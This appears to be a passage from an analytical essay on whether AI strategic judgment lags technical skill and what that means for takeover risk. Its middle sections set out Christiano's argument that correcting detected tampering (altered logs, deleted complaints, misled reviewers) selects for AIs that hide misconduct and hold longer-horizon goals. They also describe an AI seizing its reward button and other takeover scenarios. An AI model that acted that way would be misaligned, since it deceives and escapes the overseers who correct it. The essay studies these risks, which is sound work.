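The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

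These results fit the idea that judgment lags behind technical skill. Two models with similar benchmark scores differed by 17 points, which suggests that ordinary benchmarks can miss such a lag. But Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

Staff had to grade the work by hand, which limits how many tasks they can test. Having a model grade instead could hide the weakness the test is meant to detect. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5. To catch it, a grader has to open the project file and inspect the geometry, and a model that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

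The remaining weaknesses are also getting harder to name. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but its weaknesses there no longer show up as simple errors or invented facts. This definition of general intelligence leaves out dealing with other people, so a system could meet it and still be a poor strategist.

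### Could people with good tools keep up?

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that someone would build an AI able to plan over years. They argued that it still could not defeat humanity because its opponents would also have AI. They asked readers to imagine a contest between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

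Their main argument is that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term strategy, and they illustrate it with weather forecasting. Heavy computation beats simple methods over days or weeks, but beyond that even the best model does little better than the seasonal average. If business is similar, AI would make the most difference in engineering, where both firms would have it.

They also argued that developers would mostly train AI on short tasks, and that this training wouldn't encourage long-term goals. A language model with the goal of maximising its total score for predicting the next word could write "blah" endlessly, because after ten or so repetitions the next one is easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

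One commenter pointed out that the argument about prediction implies people are already close to the best possible at long-term strategy. A footnote in the essay gives a reason to doubt that they are. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

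A firm can also build a large lead without planning far ahead. If it gains 1% on its rival every week, its size relative to the rival will have grown by a factor of 13 after five years, even if it never plans more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that the human-led firm would have the same short-term tools and so wouldn't fall behind each week. That answer is reasonable if the human executive doesn't slow the firm down and the tools work as intended.

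### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

In reply, Paul Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage would be in short, well-defined decisions, and thought that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone the danger significantly. But he argued that people who relied on AI to contain other AI would be in trouble if the defending systems had the same faults as the attacking ones.

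Christiano described how those faults could arise without anyone training a model on long-term plans. In his example, a business has an AI that writes excellent code but understands the business as a whole no better than a person does. The business could reward the AI after reading its code and explanations, or it could run the code, measure how much computing it uses, and see what customers say in the first hour. Running the code is the better test, especially once the AI writes code that the staff can't fully follow.

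An AI rewarded for results in the first hour can earn a high score by faking them, whether by altering logs, deleting complaints or misleading the people who read those records. The business might discover this weeks later, when customers don't come back, then label those cases as bad behaviour and train the AI on them.

The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that anyone would notice within a few weeks. In the second case, it now cares about what happens weeks from now. If the business responds with investigations that look back over months, training favours an AI that takes those months into account. Each correction can extend how far ahead the AI looks, until the only failures left are ones that people discover too late to correct.

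Training can do this by selection alone. Christiano imagined that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. Suppose the short-term ones keep tampering and getting caught, and each round of corrections reduces their weight by a fifth. After n rounds, the share with long-term goals is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ)

The share rises to 33% after ten rounds and 82% after twenty. An honest system would gain just as much from the corrections as one that behaved well only to avoid being caught, so the business couldn't tell from the falling number of incidents which kind it had.

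One respondent objected that this could happen only if companies overlooked the problem. They argued that tampering would sometimes slip through, and that a misleading AI would hurt its own employer, much as shoddy accounting does. Christiano thought a company would notice, but could usually remove the visible problem with a little more training. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription makes sense to the person who takes it.

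The evidence since then supports the early steps better than the late ones. Cursor's coding model and the models that Beigi and colleagues studied learned to exploit their scoring, but neither case shows a model's goals extending from hours to months. The obstacles to training strategy should slow this process too, because a year-long investigation yields only one set of corrections a year.

But Christiano's mechanism doesn't require superhuman strategic judgment. It changes how far ahead an AI's goals reach, and the AI can pursue those goals with ordinary foresight and exceptional skill at short tasks such as hacking. A lag in strategic judgment would make such a system more likely to make mistakes and get caught, but it wouldn't make the system safe.

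In 2022 Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of significant trouble with this kind of tampering if developers kept using roughly the same methods, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%. He has since become more confident that advanced AI will learn well from real-world experience. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, resembles the first of the business's two options and avoids this route to longer horizons as long as nobody feeds late discoveries back into training.

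### Could a developer just ask for a billion dollars?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, wrote an essay on automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He argued that even when a task has a clear long-run measure of success, such as whether a business strategy made money, training on that measure is difficult because the results are slow and scarce. He found some comfort in this, since the same problem could slow the automation of other AI research, and companies would have a strong incentive to solve it.

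A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people reached the Moon without having practised on earlier Moon landings. He then described an AI whose only goal is for its owner to press a reward button. The owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if the account ever yields $1 billion. The owner will first withdraw the money and wait a year while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other misconduct. The owner doesn't need to be good at judging business plans. If the scarcity of billion-dollar results made the AI's task impossible, the commenter argued, no human could set out to earn a billion dollars and succeed either.

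This shows that a developer can specify a long-term goal without being able to judge the steps towards it. But it doesn't explain how an AI would learn to plan those steps, because the commenter assumed an AI that could already make and carry out long-term plans, and that assumption conflicts with the claim about feedback.

Training the skill with the button would be very slow because each attempt would take years. A batch of 128 attempts, the number Song and colleagues used for bug reports, would need only $12.8 million in starting capital, but if every attempt fell short of $1 billion, the model would learn nothing from the batch.

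The two human examples, landing on the Moon and becoming a billionaire, show that a learner can succeed at a long project it has never attempted, which is the transfer that AI companies are betting on. Neither example is conclusive, though. Engineers could test rockets, spacesuits and docking on the ground or on earlier flights, so the Moon landing is more like Barak and Edelman's bridge than like a political career. Very few of the many people who set out to become billionaires succeed, and some of those who did were mainly lucky.

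The button also has a flaw, which the commenter intended. The year of checking deters only misconduct that checking can uncover. An AI that could take control of the button would have no further reason to please its owner, and nobody could correct that failure afterwards. On this account, companies could automate much of the economy without learning to judge AI's work properly, and everything would look fine until the takeover.

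### Slower usurpers, slower advisers

A lag in strategic judgment would affect both an AI trying to outmanoeuvre a government and one trying to help it, but it would give people time. While AI systems are poor at finding allies, hiding their intentions and adapting to opponents over months, an AI that turns against people will probably make mistakes they can see, and they can learn from its failure.

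In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel argues that technical brilliance alone might not be enough for a takeover, because power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Physicists don't run the world, and training AI to be good at coding doesn't bring it much closer to running it. Games such as Diplomacy and Go are misleading because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Patel accepts, though, that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

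People could also give authority to an AI that would have struggled to win it. If companies and ministries rely on AI for most of their technical work, it will already have access to their systems and the trust of their staff. Taking control from that position would require less political skill than Johnson needed in Texas.

A lag would leave governments facing rapid technical change without much better advice on how to handle it. Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for forecasting and estimation, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that people have underrated AI's potential for high-level strategic analysis and judgment. If AI with that ability arrives a decade after AI that designs weapons or automates laboratories, people will have to make the hardest decisions about those technologies with roughly the judgment they have now.

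A lag in strategic judgment should hold back an AI trying to seize power more than one advising a government. An adviser can be useful with only some of a strategist's skills, because the government supplies the goals, the authority and knowledge of the people involved. AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters over weeks or months, and ministers can already use those forecasts. An AI acting against a government needs the full set of skills and has to work without that help, often in secret.

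In the Kenyan trial, owners of strong businesses profited from the same advice that hurt weak ones. Similarly, well-run governments may benefit from AI advisers while badly run ones choose the wrong suggestions, but no one has tested this on governments.

### Is strategy the last missing piece?

One commenter on Gooen's proposal suggested that strategic ability might be the last thing AI needs before it can take over the world. If so, building AI advisers with excellent strategic judgment would bring a takeover closer. The commenter suggested building more passive systems instead, to serve as authoritative sources of knowledge.

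Another participant called this view "Strategic Determinism" and thought it was too neat. In this view, strategic thinking is a single problem that someone will solve at a particular moment, after which the solver's AI improves itself and humanity's future is largely fixed. The participant instead expected models to improve at different aspects of strategy over a long period, with limited effects at each stage. Their rough guess was that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year. Much of what looks like strategy may also come from ordinary training. Managing a large codebase, for instance, depends more on keeping track of a lot of information than on brilliant planning.

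The objection is right about how AI is likely to develop strategic judgment, since AI has caught up with people at short-range forecasting but not yet at running a business.

Gradual progress could still have sudden effects if strategic skill came last. Suppose a takeover requires both technical and strategic success, and an AI has a 99% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. Its overall chance is about 5%. Raising the strategic chance to 50% would multiply the overall chance by ten, while raising the technical chance to 100% instead would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The longer the lag lasts, the more technical power a system will have when its strategic skill begins to catch up.

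Governments might not notice AI's strategic judgment improving. Researchers could detect AI's progress in forecasting because they had thousands of questions with known answers and a record of how well people had done on them. They have nothing comparable for choosing allies or timing a move, so a model could go from poor to excellent at these between one election and the next without researchers detecting it.
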